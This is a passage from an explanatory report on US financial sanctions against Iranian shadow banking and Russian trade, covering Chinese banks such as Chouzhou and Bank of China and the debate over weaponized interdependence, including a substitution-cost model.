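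Those reports seem more useful for building a case than for starting one. In 2025, 89 percent of the Internal Revenue Service's new criminal investigations had a main suspect who appeared in FinCEN's records, but only 12 percent began with one of those records. The pattern may be different for sanctions investigators, because they can start from intelligence about Iranian officials or exchange houses.

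FinCEN has asked for 41 more staff for 2027. Nearly half of them would work on reducing regulation under the main American law against money laundering (Jarvis, 2026, *Trump Admin Seeks $25M FinCEN Budget Boost*). TFI has also worked to cut back a requirement for companies to report their real owners to FinCEN. That makes it easier to hide behind an American shell company, though it should matter less for Iranian networks, which mostly use companies in Dubai and Hong Kong.

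In November 2026, FinCEN disclosed that someone had gained unauthorized access to a limited part of its systems. The agency took some systems offline and gave institutions with automated filing until December 30 to submit reports due since November 18. Eurasia Review's *Money Moves Faster Than The Warning*, citing Reuters, says investigators had found no sign of a breach in the database of banks' reports. But even a short interruption can delay the discovery of a suspicious payment by several weeks.

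### Iran's $9 billion in 2024

Iran moves money abroad through exchange houses and "rahbar" companies, bank affiliates that manage sanctions evasion for their clients. Eurasia Review's *Operation Economic Outcast Disrupts Iran's Global Shadow Banking Networks* reports that these firms use thousands of front companies, especially in Dubai and Hong Kong. FinCEN calls this system shadow banking.

FinCEN's *Iranian Shadow Banking* (2025) traced payments made in 2024 using suspicious activity reports filed up to July 2025 and other data on correspondent accounts. It excluded payments under $500,000 and any it could not independently link to Iran. The remaining 2,027 payments, worth about $9 billion, all went through correspondent accounts in the United States.

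| Type of company | Value of payments it sent or received | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Likely shell companies | $5bn | 56% |
| Oil companies with possible links to Iran | $4bn | 44% |
| Shipping companies | $707m | 8% |
| Investment companies | $665m | 7% |
| Companies that may buy technology for Iran | $413m | 5% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because a payment from an oil company to a shell company counts under both.

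The data showed FinCEN in some detail how the money moved. Oil buyers, mainly in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, paid front companies. Hong Kong shell companies, mostly using accounts at banks in mainland China, sent billions of dollars to other shell companies in Dubai. Some of the money went to suspected purchasing companies, which spent almost all of their money at electronics and technology firms. Just 166 companies with links to Iran took part in 95 percent of the activity.

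The $9 billion doesn't measure Iran's income, partly because the same money can be counted more than once. Suppose a trader pays a front company $10 million for oil, and the front company sends the money to a shell company in Hong Kong, which sends it to another in Dubai. If banks report all three payments, they add $30 million to the total. FinCEN also warns that suspicious activity reports can include lawful transactions and attempted payments that never went through.

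The total also excludes payments in yuan, dollar transfers on the books of a foreign bank, and payments that no American bank found suspicious. If an Iranian buyer split a $1.2 million payment into three of $400,000, each would fall below FinCEN's cutoff. The true flow through American accounts could be well above or below $9 billion.

Banks often could not catch illicit payments by checking names against the sanctions list because the companies involved were not yet on it. Between January and November 2024, a Singapore oil company used an account at an American institution to send about $500 million to an Emirati company that OFAC later listed as an Iranian front. The bank could have refused any new company with no website and large unexplained payments, but many lawful traders fit that description. Banking Exchange reports that some officials fear aggressive limits would disrupt legitimate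 payments and weaken the system that gives the United States its influence.

### The $14.7 billion since then

FinCEN's second analysis, published on November 23, 2026, identified about $14.7 billion in potentially Iranian transactions from January 2025 to August 2026. The three largest routes all led to the Emirates. Banks in China sent about $2.6 billion there, those in Singapore $981 million and those in Britain $922 million, according to JNS's *US government sanctions more than two dozen people, entities*. OFAC sanctioned more than two dozen exchange houses, front companies and individuals on the same day.

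The second total is larger mainly because it covers 20 months instead of 12. Its monthly average was $735 million, compared with $750 million in 2024. Мінфін's *$14,7 млрд через тіньові фінансові мережі* (2026) reports that FinCEN thought the volume might have fallen, possibly because its pressure had partly disrupted the networks.

A difference of 2 percent is far too small to support that conclusion by itself, though FinCEN may have seen a sharper fall toward the end of the period. Missing reports could also explain a late fall. L'Identità's *Assedio finanziario all’Iran* says that the analysis used 4,983 reports banks had filed before the Treasury began its campaign against Iran in late August. Banks would have had little time to report that summer's payments, whereas the first analysis allowed seven months after the end of 2024 for reports to come in. However, the June 2025 guidance may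 have led banks to report more payments, which could hide a real decline.

Neither total includes everything the Treasury has connected to Iran's sanctions evasion. In October 2026 FinCEN said that agents of A7, a Russian-linked payment network that Iran also uses, had processed more than $17 billion since January 2025. Much of that money may have been unrelated to Iran.

The Treasury also seeks information from people inside these networks, who may know a company's real owner when its bank does not. In September 2026 FinCEN appealed to people around the world to report Iranian sanctions evasion, offering rewards of 10 to 30 percent of any penalties it collects. An accountant who exposes a Dubai shell company may therefore get nothing if the company has no money within American reach, even if OFAC adds the company to its sanctions list.

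## Chinese state banks between US sanctions and Beijing's law

The largest route in FinCEN's latest analysis of Iran started at banks in China, but the Treasury has not penalized any of China's biggest banks over Iran. Those banks still take American sanctions seriously. In 2020 they became wary of serving Hong Kong officials whom the United States had sanctioned for carrying out Beijing's policy.

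### The Hong Kong Autonomy Act

President Trump signed the Hong Kong Autonomy Act on July 14, 2020, two weeks after China imposed a national security law on the territory. The act requires the State Department to name foreigners who materially contribute to China's failure to respect Hong Kong's promised autonomy. The Treasury then has to name any foreign bank that knowingly conducts a significant transaction with one of them.

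| Step | Deadline | First round |
|---|---|---|
| State Department names people | 90 days after the act became law | Ten people, October 14, 2020 |
| Treasury names banks | 30 to 60 days after that report | No banks, December 11, 2020 |
| President imposes at least five of ten penalties on a named bank | One year after the bank is named | No bank to penalize |
| President imposes all ten | Two years after the bank is named | No bank to penalize |

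The ten people included Carrie Lam, then Hong Kong's chief executive, and Xia Baolong, Beijing's top official for Hong Kong affairs. OFAC had already put all ten on its main list in August.

The penalties vary greatly in severity. According to the South China Morning Post's *How the US uses the dollar payments system to impose sanctions*, they include bans on foreign exchange dealings, on payments and loans through American institutions, on American investment in the bank's shares or debt, and on dealing directly in new US government securities. The president can also freeze the bank's property, restrict American exports to it, stop it from holding US government funds, bar its officers from the country, and sanction its top executives.

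A lenient president could choose the five mildest penalties and leave a bank's dollar payments alone for another year. The timetable therefore gave a bank plenty of time to close an account. The president could also waive the penalties on national security grounds, or remove a bank from the list if its dealings had done no lasting harm, were unlikely to recur, and had been reversed or made up for.

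### Carrie Lam's cash

In November 2020 Lam told a Hong Kong television channel that no bank would serve her. The government paid her salary of about HK$5.2 million (US$670,000) a year in cash, and she kept piles of it at home.

A Hong Kong dollar salary paid into a local account has no US connection, so primary sanctions gave local banks no reason to refuse it. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority told banks in August that foreign governments' unilateral sanctions had no legal force in the territory. But Bloomberg reported the same month that large state-owned banks, including Bank of China and China Construction Bank, had become cautious about opening accounts for the sanctioned officials.

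Lam didn't say which banks had refused her, or whether she had asked all of them. She may have preferred cash to putting a state bank at risk. Either way, the threat of US sanctions kept Hong Kong's leader, whom Beijing had chosen, from using Chinese state banks.

The Treasury's next report, in May 2021, named no banks either. The banks may have avoided every significant transaction, but the Treasury also had good reason not to look closely for any. If it had named Bank of China, the president would have had a year to choose between penalizing one of the world's largest banks and publicly backing down.

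### Why state-owned banks complied

China's four largest banks, all state-owned, had about $1.1 trillion in dollar funding at the end of 2019, according to Bloomberg. If one of them borrows $100 million for three months and lends it to a shipping company for five years, it has to renew the borrowing or find new lenders every three months. If American banks could no longer deal with it, its lenders would want their money back long before the shipping company had to repay. Beijing could offer dollars from its reserves, but the bank would still need someone to process its payments in New York.

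Some Chinese banks operate inside the American financial system. Bank of China and Bank of Communications were among the 47 members of CHIPS in 2020, according to the South China Morning Post, and had to follow American sanctions to remain members. China Merchants Bank has a New York branch that holds correspondent accounts for other banks. It passed American rules on to those customers in a notice explaining that Section 311 prohibited it from maintaining accounts for Banco Delta Asia and FBME, among others (China Merchants Bank, 2023).

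A salary account earns a bank so little that even a tiny risk to its dollar business isn't worth taking. The reasoning behind de-risking therefore applies to Bank of China too, even though Washington seems very unlikely to cut it off over one official's salary. The bank might decide differently if the business were a large share of Iran's oil trade, or if Beijing punished it for refusing the account.

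China has made its banks' dollar payments harder for American officials to follow, partly through offshore clearing in Hong Kong. On the mainland, a system set up in 2008 lets banks settle dollar payments among themselves, then clear the remainder in the United States as one combined transaction. Guan Tao, an economist at Bank of China's investment bank, said in the South China Morning Post in 2020 that this could help banks get around American sanctions, though they still might not escape American jurisdiction.

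### Kunlun and Dandong

The United States has penalized Chinese banks that were small and did little business in America. In July 2012 the Treasury barred American banks from keeping correspondent accounts for Bank of Kunlun, which belongs to the state oil company CNPC. The Treasury said Kunlun had moved hundreds of millions of dollars for sanctioned Iranian banks. The measure did not freeze Kunlun's assets, and The Maritime Executive's *US Treasury Says Sanctions on Iran's Bankers Are Coming Soon* describes it as a softer kind of sanction.

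After the 2012 sanctions, Kunlun had much less to lose by serving Iran, and it became China's main bank for paying for Iranian oil. The sanctions protected the dollar system from Kunlun's Iranian business, but they also gave China a bank that could do this business without endangering the big four state banks.

Bank of Dandong, near the North Korean border, lost its American accounts under Section 311 in November 2017. FinCEN had found that companies linked to sanctioned North Korean entities accounted for about 17 percent of the bank's customer transactions through the United States between May 2012 and May 2015. China protested, but the case seems to have caused no wider trouble in its banking system.

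### The subpoenas of 2019

American courts can also demand Chinese banks' records. Prosecutors in Washington subpoenaed three Chinese banks to learn how a Hong Kong company had moved more than $100 million that they believed was for North Korea's Foreign Trade Bank. Press reports identified the three as Bank of Communications, China Merchants Bank and Shanghai Pudong Development Bank.

The banks argued that Chinese law prohibited them from handing over the records directly, and that prosecutors should request them from the Chinese government under a legal assistance treaty. A federal judge didn't expect that route to work. She ordered the banks to comply in March 2019 and held them in contempt in April. She fined each bank $50,000 a day but suspended the fines while they appealed. They lost the appeal in July.

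Two of the banks had American branches and had accepted American jurisdiction when they opened them. The third had only correspondent accounts, but the USA PATRIOT Act lets the government subpoena records about such an account even when the bank keeps them abroad. Records in China can show who was behind a company when the payment message in New York doesn't. If the bank refuses the subpoena, the government can order American banks to close the account. In January 2021 Congress extended the subpoena power to records of any account at a foreign bank that has a correspondent account in the United States.

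### Payments with Russia after December 2023

On December 22, 2023, President Biden signed an order that threatened foreign banks with sanctions if they handled significant transactions for Russia's military industry. The Treasury didn't have to show that a bank knew a transaction was connected to that industry. A bank processing payment for machine parts sold to Russia through a trading company would have to check the goods as well as the names of the parties.

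Zhejiang Chouzhou Commercial Bank, a major channel for Russian trade with China, told Russian and Belarusian customers in February 2024 that it would stop their payments. In March, the newspaper Izvestia said that Ping An Bank and Bank of Ningbo no longer accepted yuan payments from Russia (The Moscow Times, 2024). The Kremlin admitted that American and European pressure on China was causing "certain problems".

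In June 2024 the Treasury widened its threat of secondary sanctions to cover dealings with most sanctioned Russians, including the country's largest banks. Bank of China halted payments with sanctioned Russian lenders later that month. The Moscow Times (2024) reported that traders were turning to small Chinese banks near the border, which hoped to escape American attention for a while. Trade continued, and the yuan's share of payments for Russian exports had risen from 0.4 percent before the invasion to more than a third.

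### How Russian payments came back to Chouzhou

Chouzhou is a regional bank in Yiwu, an eastern Chinese city famous for its wholesale markets. FintecDaily's *一条代理行链条上的稠州银行* (2026) reports that the bank works with nearly 1,000 other banks, handled more than $130 billion in international payments in 2025, and ended that year with assets of 396 billion yuan (roughly $55 billion).

Chouzhou says it stopped working directly with Russian customers after the 2023 order. But the *Wall Street Journal* examined about 3,500 transactions that A7, the Russian payment network, made from late 2024 to mid-2025, and found that Chouzhou received A7's payments more often than any other bank. One payment of about $1.5 million was for a St. Petersburg buyer's purchase of 40 tons of molybdenum trioxide, a compound used in heat-resistant alloys, according to The Insider's *Китайский банк чаще других фигурировал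 в платежах российской A7*.

A *New York Times* investigation shows how such payments could reach American banks. In January 2025 a Russian company bought $73,000 of parts for electronic warfare systems from a Hong Kong distributor. First Abu Dhabi Bank sent the money to Chouzhou's account at Bank of America. That account pooled many Chouzhou customers' money, and the transfer order Bank of America received did not include details of the goods or the real buyer, according to Antena 3's *Sancțiunile împotriva Rusiei, ocolite prin sistemul bancar de corespondență*.

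Bank of America closed Chouzhou's account in June 2025 without explanation. Chouzhou could still offer dollar payments to dozens of other banks through Citibank, JPMorgan and Standard Chartered. The Treasury said in 2016 that American banks don't have to check the customers of a bank like Chouzhou, but they do have to check whether the bank can monitor those customers itself.

Iranian companies also tried to use Chouzhou. TRM Labs, a company that traces illicit payments, found more than 900 accounts at Chinese banks in leaked Iranian payment instructions, about 240 of them at Chouzhou. The instructions don't prove that money arrived, and the bank disputes some of the account data and called the *Times* report seriously inaccurate. After the United States sanctioned A7 in October 2026, Chouzhou opened an internal inquiry but said it couldn't confirm whether the payments had come from Russia,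 according to Soha's *Một thực thể nhỏ bé, ẩn mình giúp Nga và Iran*.

American officials watched Chouzhou under both Biden and Trump. Former officials told the *Journal* that they had trouble establishing what the bank knew, and worried about relations with Beijing and risks to China's financial system. FintecDaily searched OFAC's lists on November 13, 2026, and found the bank on neither the SDN List nor the list of foreign banks that face correspondent account sanctions.

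Uncertainty about what the bank knew is a reason for caution, but it didn't legally prevent the US from acting. The 2023 order on Russia didn't require knowledge, and Section 311 requires only reasonable grounds for a money-laundering concern. Worries about Beijing probably mattered more than this uncertainty.

### Beijing's rules against obeying Washington

China's Commerce Ministry issued blocking rules on January 9, 2021. They cover foreign laws that wrongly restrict normal business between Chinese companies and a third country, such as American laws that allow sanctions on Chinese banks for serving Iran. Article 5 requires a Chinese company to report such a restriction within 30 days. Article 7 lets the ministry order that the foreign measures be "not accepted, executed, or observed". A company can ask for an exemption under Article 8. If it obeys the foreign law without an exemption,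 Article 9 lets the injured party sue it for damages, and Article 13 allows a fine.

Until the ministry issues an order, the rules don't forbid a bank from turning down Iranian business. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 requires no such order. Article 12 prohibits any organization or individual from carrying out or helping to carry out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens and organizations. Those harmed can sue in a Chinese court.

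Suppose a private refiner in Shandong that is on OFAC's list for buying Iranian oil asks its bank to make a yuan payment. The refiner can sue the bank under Article 12 if it refuses, but the United States can close the bank's accounts in New York if it agrees. A bank that refuses is unlikely to mention OFAC in writing, because its best defense in a Chinese court would be a commercial reason, such as the refiner's debts.

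The EU's blocking law has led to similar lawsuits. After a German telecom company cut off Iran's Bank Melli in 2018, the European Court of Justice put the burden on companies in such cases to prove that they had a reason other than American sanctions (Mondaq, 2026). If a Chinese court did the same, banks would face much greater risk under Article 12.

Beijing has so far been careful about forcing its big banks to choose between US sanctions and Chinese law. In August 2021 it postponed a plan to extend the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law to Hong Kong, where international banks worried about conflicting obligations. State-owned refiners still largely follow American sanctions on Iranian crude, while Beijing allows private refiners to buy it. Small banks and private refiners can therefore carry on the risky trade while the state's largest companies keep their access to dollars.

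Beijing went further in 2026, when it told domestic companies not to comply with US sanctions on several private refiners, according to Mediafax. It has also introduced measures against foreign people and organizations that help enforce restrictions on Chinese companies. Beijing risks embarrassment if its own state banks quietly ignore its instructions. A local bank without New York accounts has much less to lose by obeying than the state banks do.

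China can also make banks abroad wary of dealing with those it sanctions. On August 5, 2026, it banned people and organizations in China from dealing with Human Rights in China, an American group. In September the London branch of Bank of East Asia, a Hong Kong bank, returned a payment that the group had sent to a British business. Human Rights in China's *London Bank Issues Unexplained Cancellation of HRIC Payment Following China Sanctions* says the bank questioned the business about its relationship with the group but refused to explain the decision. The timing makes the sanctions a likely cause. If so, the bank applied Chinese sanctions to a payment in Britain, much as Chinese banks apply US sanctions in Hong Kong.

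### Operation Economic Outcast

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent launched Operation Economic Outcast on August 24, 2026, about six months into the US and Israeli war with Iran. The campaign aims to cut Iran's remaining financial links with the rest of the world. Bessent said that every country would get a deadline to end the Iran-related business the United States had identified, and that the Treasury would act against countries that missed it. The Treasury also made it possible to sanction anyone operating in five sectors of Iran's economy: digital assets, technology, gold, aviation and shipping.

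OFAC listed nearly 60 people, companies and ships that day. Several of the Chinese targets belonged to a network around Sweet Ocean Industrial, a Hong Kong company that the Treasury accused of buying laser equipment for an Iranian military university. Four other Hong Kong companies had each sent the network tens of thousands of dollars, according to The Business Times' *US ‘D-Day’ Iran sanctions hit dozens of Chinese firms*. Derek Scissors, who studies Chinese investment at the American Enterprise Institute, called such listings meaningless because new companies can replace the old ones faster than OFAC can list them.

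That may be too harsh. A replacement company needs a bank account and suppliers who trust it, and getting them can delay a purchase. But a bank with hundreds of such accounts would be a much more valuable target than any one of the companies.

| Date in 2026 | Main financial targets | Location |
|---|---|---|
| September 4 | Golden Global Investment Bank | Turkey |
| September 14 | VTB Bank | Russia |
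| October 1 | A7 network and its agents | Russia, the Emirates and elsewhere |
| October 15 | International Development Bank; BICSA | Iraq; Cuba |
| November 23 | Exchange houses and front companies | Mainly Iran and Dubai |

None of these banks is Chinese. The Treasury's Section 311 proposals targeted the Emirati branches of Egypt's Banque Misr and Pakistan's United Bank Limited. VTB was the largest bank on the list, but it had been under American sanctions since February 2022. Mondaq's *OFAC Targets Financial And Digital Asset Networks Under Operation Economic Outcast* explains that the new listing mainly increased the risk for other foreign banks that deal with VTB.

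The United States continued to target Chinese companies. On September 29 it sanctioned 13 people and companies in Russia, Hong Kong, China and Pakistan over Iranian weapons purchases, according to The Kyiv Independent's *U.S. Treasury cracks down on Russian shadow banking network funding Iran*. The Straits Times' *US sanctions alleged Iran ‘shadow-banking’ networks* reported that the November sanctions included one company in Hong Kong.

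### Banks too large to sanction

When reporters asked Bessent why he didn't penalize every offender at once, he replied, "Why would I want to blow up the global financial system?" If the United States blocked one of China's four largest banks, American importers couldn't pay many of their suppliers, and foreign lenders might not get their dollars back. The economist Cliff Tan argued in 2020 that cutting off the agency that manages China's reserves could also force it to sell much of its $1.08 trillion in US Treasury securities, which could make markets plunge.

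This is a convincing reason to spare the big four, but a much weaker one to spare Chouzhou, which holds less than 0.1 percent of China's banking assets. Chouzhou is several times as large as Bank of Dandong was, and dozens of foreign banks use it to get access to dollars, so closing its accounts would cause some disruption. The Treasury could limit the damage by giving customers time to move, as it did with a temporary license for the Iraqi bank in October.

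The risk of Chinese retaliation applies to smaller banks too. Jim Mullinax, a former State Department sanctions official, said China would retaliate, though he expected its reaction to depend on the size of the bank. The United States had already accepted some of this risk when it sanctioned Chinese refiners. Sanctioning a bank would be a more serious step, because the bank's other customers would lose access to dollar payments along with the Iranians.

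The timing in August also suggests a diplomatic motive. Presidents Trump and Xi were due to meet in Washington a month later and discuss extending a one-year trade truce from October 2025. The Treasury sanctioned more Chinese companies within days of the September summit, but had still not sanctioned a Chinese bank by early December. A wish to preserve the truce explains this better than a wish to avoid trouble before the summit, which would not have stopped the Treasury from acting afterwards.

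The threat may also have worked without any penalty. Bessent wanted foreign banks to correct themselves during what he called a "cure period", and large Chinese banks have often dropped risky customers. FinCEN's figures on payments from China end in August 2026, so they can't show whether Chinese banks cut back after the campaign began. Chouzhou's history is a reason for doubt, because payments for Russian buyers kept arriving after the bank had officially stopped serving Russians.

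China publicly rejected the campaign almost immediately, and Russia and Pakistan said on August 27 that they would keep trading with Iran. Mullinax warned that other countries would refuse to cooperate if China did. But Pakistan doesn't have China's protection, and in December the Treasury went ahead with its proposal against United Bank Limited.

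## Objections to the theory and limits of the power

Farrell and Newman explain where the power to cut off foreign banks comes from, but say less about when a government will be willing to use it or what it will gain. Several critics published their objections in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, a 2021 volume that Drezner edited with Farrell and Newman.

### When any kind of leverage counts

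Drezner complains that public commentary now treats everything as weaponized. Writers use the word to attract attention and make threats look bigger. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, fears that China would exploit its central place in medical supply chains proved exaggerated. A government that sees such threats everywhere could needlessly damage its relations with China.

Some of the volume's cases fit the theory only loosely. Stuster describes a chapter by Mikhail Krutikhin on Gazprom, the Russian state gas company. When Gazprom cuts off a European customer, it is mostly refusing to sell its own gas, which is the kind of pressure Hirschman described in 1945. The customer can look for another seller, and Krutikhin concludes that Europe's search for other supplies helped undermine Russia's efforts.

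Another chapter, by Florian Bodamer and Kaija Schilde, covers the American decision to remove Turkey from the F-35 fighter program. Turkish companies made parts for the aircraft, and replacing them was likely to cost more than $1.5 billion, whereas JPMorgan can close a small foreign bank's account for almost nothing. Excluding Turkey was expensive for the other members because countries in the F-35 program depended on one another much more equally than banks do in dollar clearing.

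Farrell and Newman share some of this concern that the term is being stretched. Their original theory requires a state to have jurisdiction over a hub and institutions that can use it, and these conditions can also be used to rule out loose cases. Dollar clearing easily meets both. The objection is mostly to careless use of the term, and it matters more when applying the theory to a new industry.

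### Economic damage and changed policy

Bruce Jentleson argues in the same volume that Farrell and Newman measure power and pay too little attention to influence, meaning whether the target does what the sanctioning government wants. *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026), which proposes a mathematical model of coercion, points out that they also do not explain how outside pressure changes a country's policy through its internal politics.

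Closing the same number of correspondent accounts could have opposite political effects. If sanctions stop a country's importers from paying for machinery, the importers may persuade ministers to compromise. Or smugglers with friends in the government may take over the trade, get rich and lobby for the confrontation to continue.

Farrell and Newman could fairly reply that they set out to explain the capacity for coercion, and that such a theory doesn't have to predict whether coercion succeeds. But a government choosing a policy needs to know how often it works.

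Drezner thinks hub power makes governments more likely to attempt coercion but doesn't change much about what makes it succeed. Sanctions still work better when the demand is clear and the two sides don't expect to clash again. A government that expects more clashes has good reason to resist, because any concession could weaken it next time. Countries therefore tend to sanction the rivals that are least likely to concede. Allies concede more easily, and hub power makes it easier to threaten them too.

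| Target | Economic effect | Change in policy |
|---|---|---|
| Iran, 2012–2015 | Oil exports fell sharply, though several measures hit at once | Iran negotiated and accepted limits on its nuclear program |
| European companies trading with Iran, from 2018 | Threatened loss of American business | Many left Iran, against the EU's wishes |
| Iran and Venezuela in Trump's first term | Severe financial isolation | No concessions, in Drezner's judgment |
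| Russia from 2022 | Most sanctioned banks lost their dollar correspondents | Russia was still fighting in Ukraine years later |

In his chapter, Thomas Oatley finds a similar pattern. Financial sanctions worked first against terrorist groups and then helped bring Iran to the negotiating table, but they have been less effective against Russia, a more powerful state. American measures also threatened to bankrupt the Russian aluminum company Rusal and the Chinese telecom company ZTE, which, according to Drezner, the Trump administration had neither expected nor wanted.

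The best-known attempt to count how often sanctions succeed is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* by Hufbauer, Schott, Elliott and Oegg, whose third edition came out in 2007. They studied 204 episodes since the First World War and judged 34 percent at least partly successful. They gave each episode two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sanctioning country got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. An episode counted as a success if the product of the scores was at least 9, so both had to be at least 3.

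The measured success rate of sanctions depends heavily on how each case is judged. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes that an earlier edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* had found among 115 cases, and accepted only five. He judged that force had settled 18 of the others, the target had never conceded in eight, six did not count as economic sanctions, and three were unclear. His count lowers the success rate for the same cases from 35 percent to 4 percent.

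Most of the cases behind these figures involved older tools such as trade embargoes and cuts in aid, so neither figure measures how often cutting banks off from dollars succeeds. Both counts also miss many successful threats. If a bank in Istanbul drops its Iranian customers after a call from the Treasury, the United States doesn't need to impose sanctions, and the case may never enter a database.

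In *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) find some of these hidden cases by using language models to search analysts' reports and companies' calls with investors for threats and reactions to them. Western firms mostly reported complying with American demands to sell less of certain technologies to China, while Chinese firms responded to semiconductor controls by spending more on their own research. This is good evidence that pressure changes what companies do, but China's government had not changed the policies that Washington objected to.

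### The firms that run the hubs

In Farrell and Newman's theory, a state with the right laws can make the company that runs a hub obey. Natasha Tusikov's chapter on American internet companies gives the companies a larger role. They run payment services, advertising, domain names and online marketplaces, so they can watch and exclude users. A state that wants to use these powers has to work through businesses with plans of their own.

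Companies can also change what the state wants. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) gives the example of Nvidia, an American chip designer. The Commerce Department blocked Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China, even though the company had designed the chip to comply with earlier export limits. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied President Trump in person in 2025, arguing that the United States was better off if China depended on American-designed chips than if it had none. Trump then dropped the ban. Security experts and former officials from Trump's first term protested in a letter to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.

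Lutnick had already said on television that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Chinese officials were so offended that they told developers not to buy the H20, and a regulator later banned purchases of all Nvidia chips. The US government kept its legal power over Nvidia's exports throughout, but first the supplier and then the customers' government affected whether that power was useful.

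Banks have much less reason to lobby for sanctioned customers than Nvidia, which stood to lose a huge market, because most of these accounts earn little compared with the possible penalties. American banks would probably fight much harder if the Treasury proposed to cut off Bank of China, which is one of several reasons to expect that the Treasury won't.

Farrell and Newman can fit such lobbying into their second condition by saying that a government has weak institutions for using a measure if its companies can talk it out of that measure. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. Someone who looked only at American export law in early 2025 would have overestimated how firmly Washington would keep chips from China.

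### Targets that prepare

According to Drezner, many attempts at coercion have failed because the targets anticipated them. Amrita Narlikar's chapter discusses how states can resist. Harold James argues that frequent use of a hub gives everyone else a reason to build ways around it, and that overuse has replaced overextension as the threat to hegemony.

Farrell and Newman had already warned in 2019 that heavy use of hubs would lead targets to look for ways to avoid them. The disagreement is mainly about how quickly targets can do so. After the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, European governments set up a special channel to let their companies keep trading with Iran, but many of the companies left Iran anyway. Stuster adds that Russia and China had made only limited progress with their own payment systems by 2021.

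It is also hard to tell how much of this preparation responds to sanctions. Stuster thinks a rising power like China would want its own networks even if Washington had never penalized a bank, simply because Washington could. If he is right, restraint would slow the search for alternatives less than James expects.

### How much a small alternative is worth

In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2026), Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger argue that a lead as large as the dollar's, which often reassures American officials, can hide a rapid loss of power. In their model, a target complies if doing so leaves it better off than losing access to everything the dominant country controls. The dominant country's power is therefore the gap between what the target has when it complies and what it could manage alone. That gap depends on how good the target's substitutes are.

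A standard price index shows how this works. Suppose a country buys financial services from several foreign suppliers. Supplier $k$ charges $p_k$, and $a_k$ measures how well its service suits the buyers. The cost of one unit of the combined service is

$$P = \left(\sum_k a_k\,p_k^{1-e}\right)^{1/(1-e)}.$$

Here $e$ is the elasticity of substitution, which is higher when buyers can more easily replace one supplier with another. Each supplier's share of spending equals its share of the sum in brackets. If suppliers with a combined share $s$ withdraw, the sum shrinks to $1-s$ of its former size, and the cost becomes

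$$P' = P\,(1-s)^{-1/(e-1)}.$$

With $e = 3$, the exponent is $-1/2$. A country that loses suppliers with a 90 percent share then pays $1/\sqrt{0.1}$, or 3.16 times as much. If their share was 80 percent, it pays 2.24 times as much.

| Share withdrawn | Cost multiplied by, if $e=3$ | If $e=1.78$ | If $e=6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.47 | 46.6 | 1.82 |
| 90% | 3.16 | 19.1 | 1.58 |
| 80% | 2.24 | 7.9 | 1.38 |
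| 50% | 1.41 | 2.4 | 1.15 |
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.02 |

Suppose a service initially costs $1. A dominant supplier with 90 percent of the market can add $2.16 to that cost by withdrawing, while one with 80 percent can add only $1.24. Falling from 90 to 80 percent therefore removes more than two-fifths of the damage the supplier can do. Falling to 70 percent lowers the added cost by less, to 83 cents, so a competitor's first gains in share reduce the leader's power the most.

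The value of 3 is only a convenient choice. Clayton and colleagues use 1.78 for financial services, which are hard to replace, and 6 for a combined bundle of goods and other services. This difference helps explain why finance gives the United States so much power even though most countries spend little on it, while China's power comes almost entirely from manufacturing.

The formula leaves several things out:

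- The elasticity stays the same however much the buyer has lost.
- The remaining suppliers keep their old prices and can serve everyone who comes to them.
- Buyers have had time to reorganize. In the first weeks of a cutoff the damage could be much worse.
- The share refers only to foreign suppliers, and the buyer may also be able to use a domestic one.

The loss of power is smaller in Clayton and colleagues' full measure, which allows for domestic suppliers and for the modest part that finance plays in most firms' spending. Suppose a country spends 5 percent of its input budget on finance and buys a fifth of that abroad. With their settings, losing a group that supplies 90 percent of those foreign services would reduce firms' profits by about 13 percent. If the group supplied 80 percent, the loss would be about 9 percent. The group's power would fall by roughly a third, still much more than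 its share.

Those very high shares mostly belong to the United States and its allies combined. Using 2019 data, Clayton and colleagues find that an "American coalition", which includes the euro area, Britain, Switzerland, Japan and others, often supplies more than 80 or 90 percent of a country's foreign financial services. The United States alone supplies less and has considerably less power. This is hard to reconcile with Drezner's view that a state at the center of a network no longer needs other countries' cooperation. Both the finding and Drezner's view could be right if the fear of losing dollar accounts makes European banks cooperate whatever their governments want, but then Washington's power depends on banks continuing to believe the threat.

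Clayton and colleagues think a Chinese alternative with 10 percent of the market would let a medium-sized country withstand much of the coalition's pressure. That assumes the Chinese banks would serve the country. The largest ones often refuse customers under American sanctions, so they may help a target much less than their market share suggests. A 10 percent share held by small banks that don't need dollar clearing in New York would help more than the same share held by Bank of China.

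Russia is their main example of successful preparation. After 2014 it developed a domestic payment system and connected to Chinese ones, which they say helps explain why the 2022 sanctions had a somewhat muted effect. These systems probably did help, but the EU also left Gazprombank connected so that EU countries could keep buying gas, and Russia could not have earned much foreign money through any payment system without something to sell.

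The model also formalizes James's warning about overuse. Suppose the American payment system is worth $100 to a country and its own system would be worth $60. The United States can demand concessions worth up to $40. If it demands the full $40, the country is left with $60 whether it complies or not, so it gains nothing from the better system. It would gain from improving its own, and the easiest way to do that is to make its banks use it. In Clayton and colleagues' simplest case, every country reasons this way and bans the American system, and all end up poorer.

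If the United States could bind itself never to demand more than $20, the country would keep $80 and want to stay, and Washington would get $20 instead of nothing. Clayton and colleagues suggest that international organizations have partly served this purpose, because their rules make a promise of restraint easier to believe.

Real governments have been much slower to leave the dollar system than those in the simplest case. Countries that aren't heavily sanctioned have barely moved toward the yuan since 2021. The United States may still be letting them keep enough of the gains to make staying worthwhile, or they may think any system they built would work too poorly to be worth the trouble.

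### China and rare earths

Farrell and Newman argue in *The Weaponized World Economy* (2025), a *Foreign Affairs* cover story, that the United States used chokepoints in finance, information and technology on its own for more than two decades, but now has to defend itself against other countries' chokepoints too. They date the change to June 2025, when Washington announced a "framework deal" with China.

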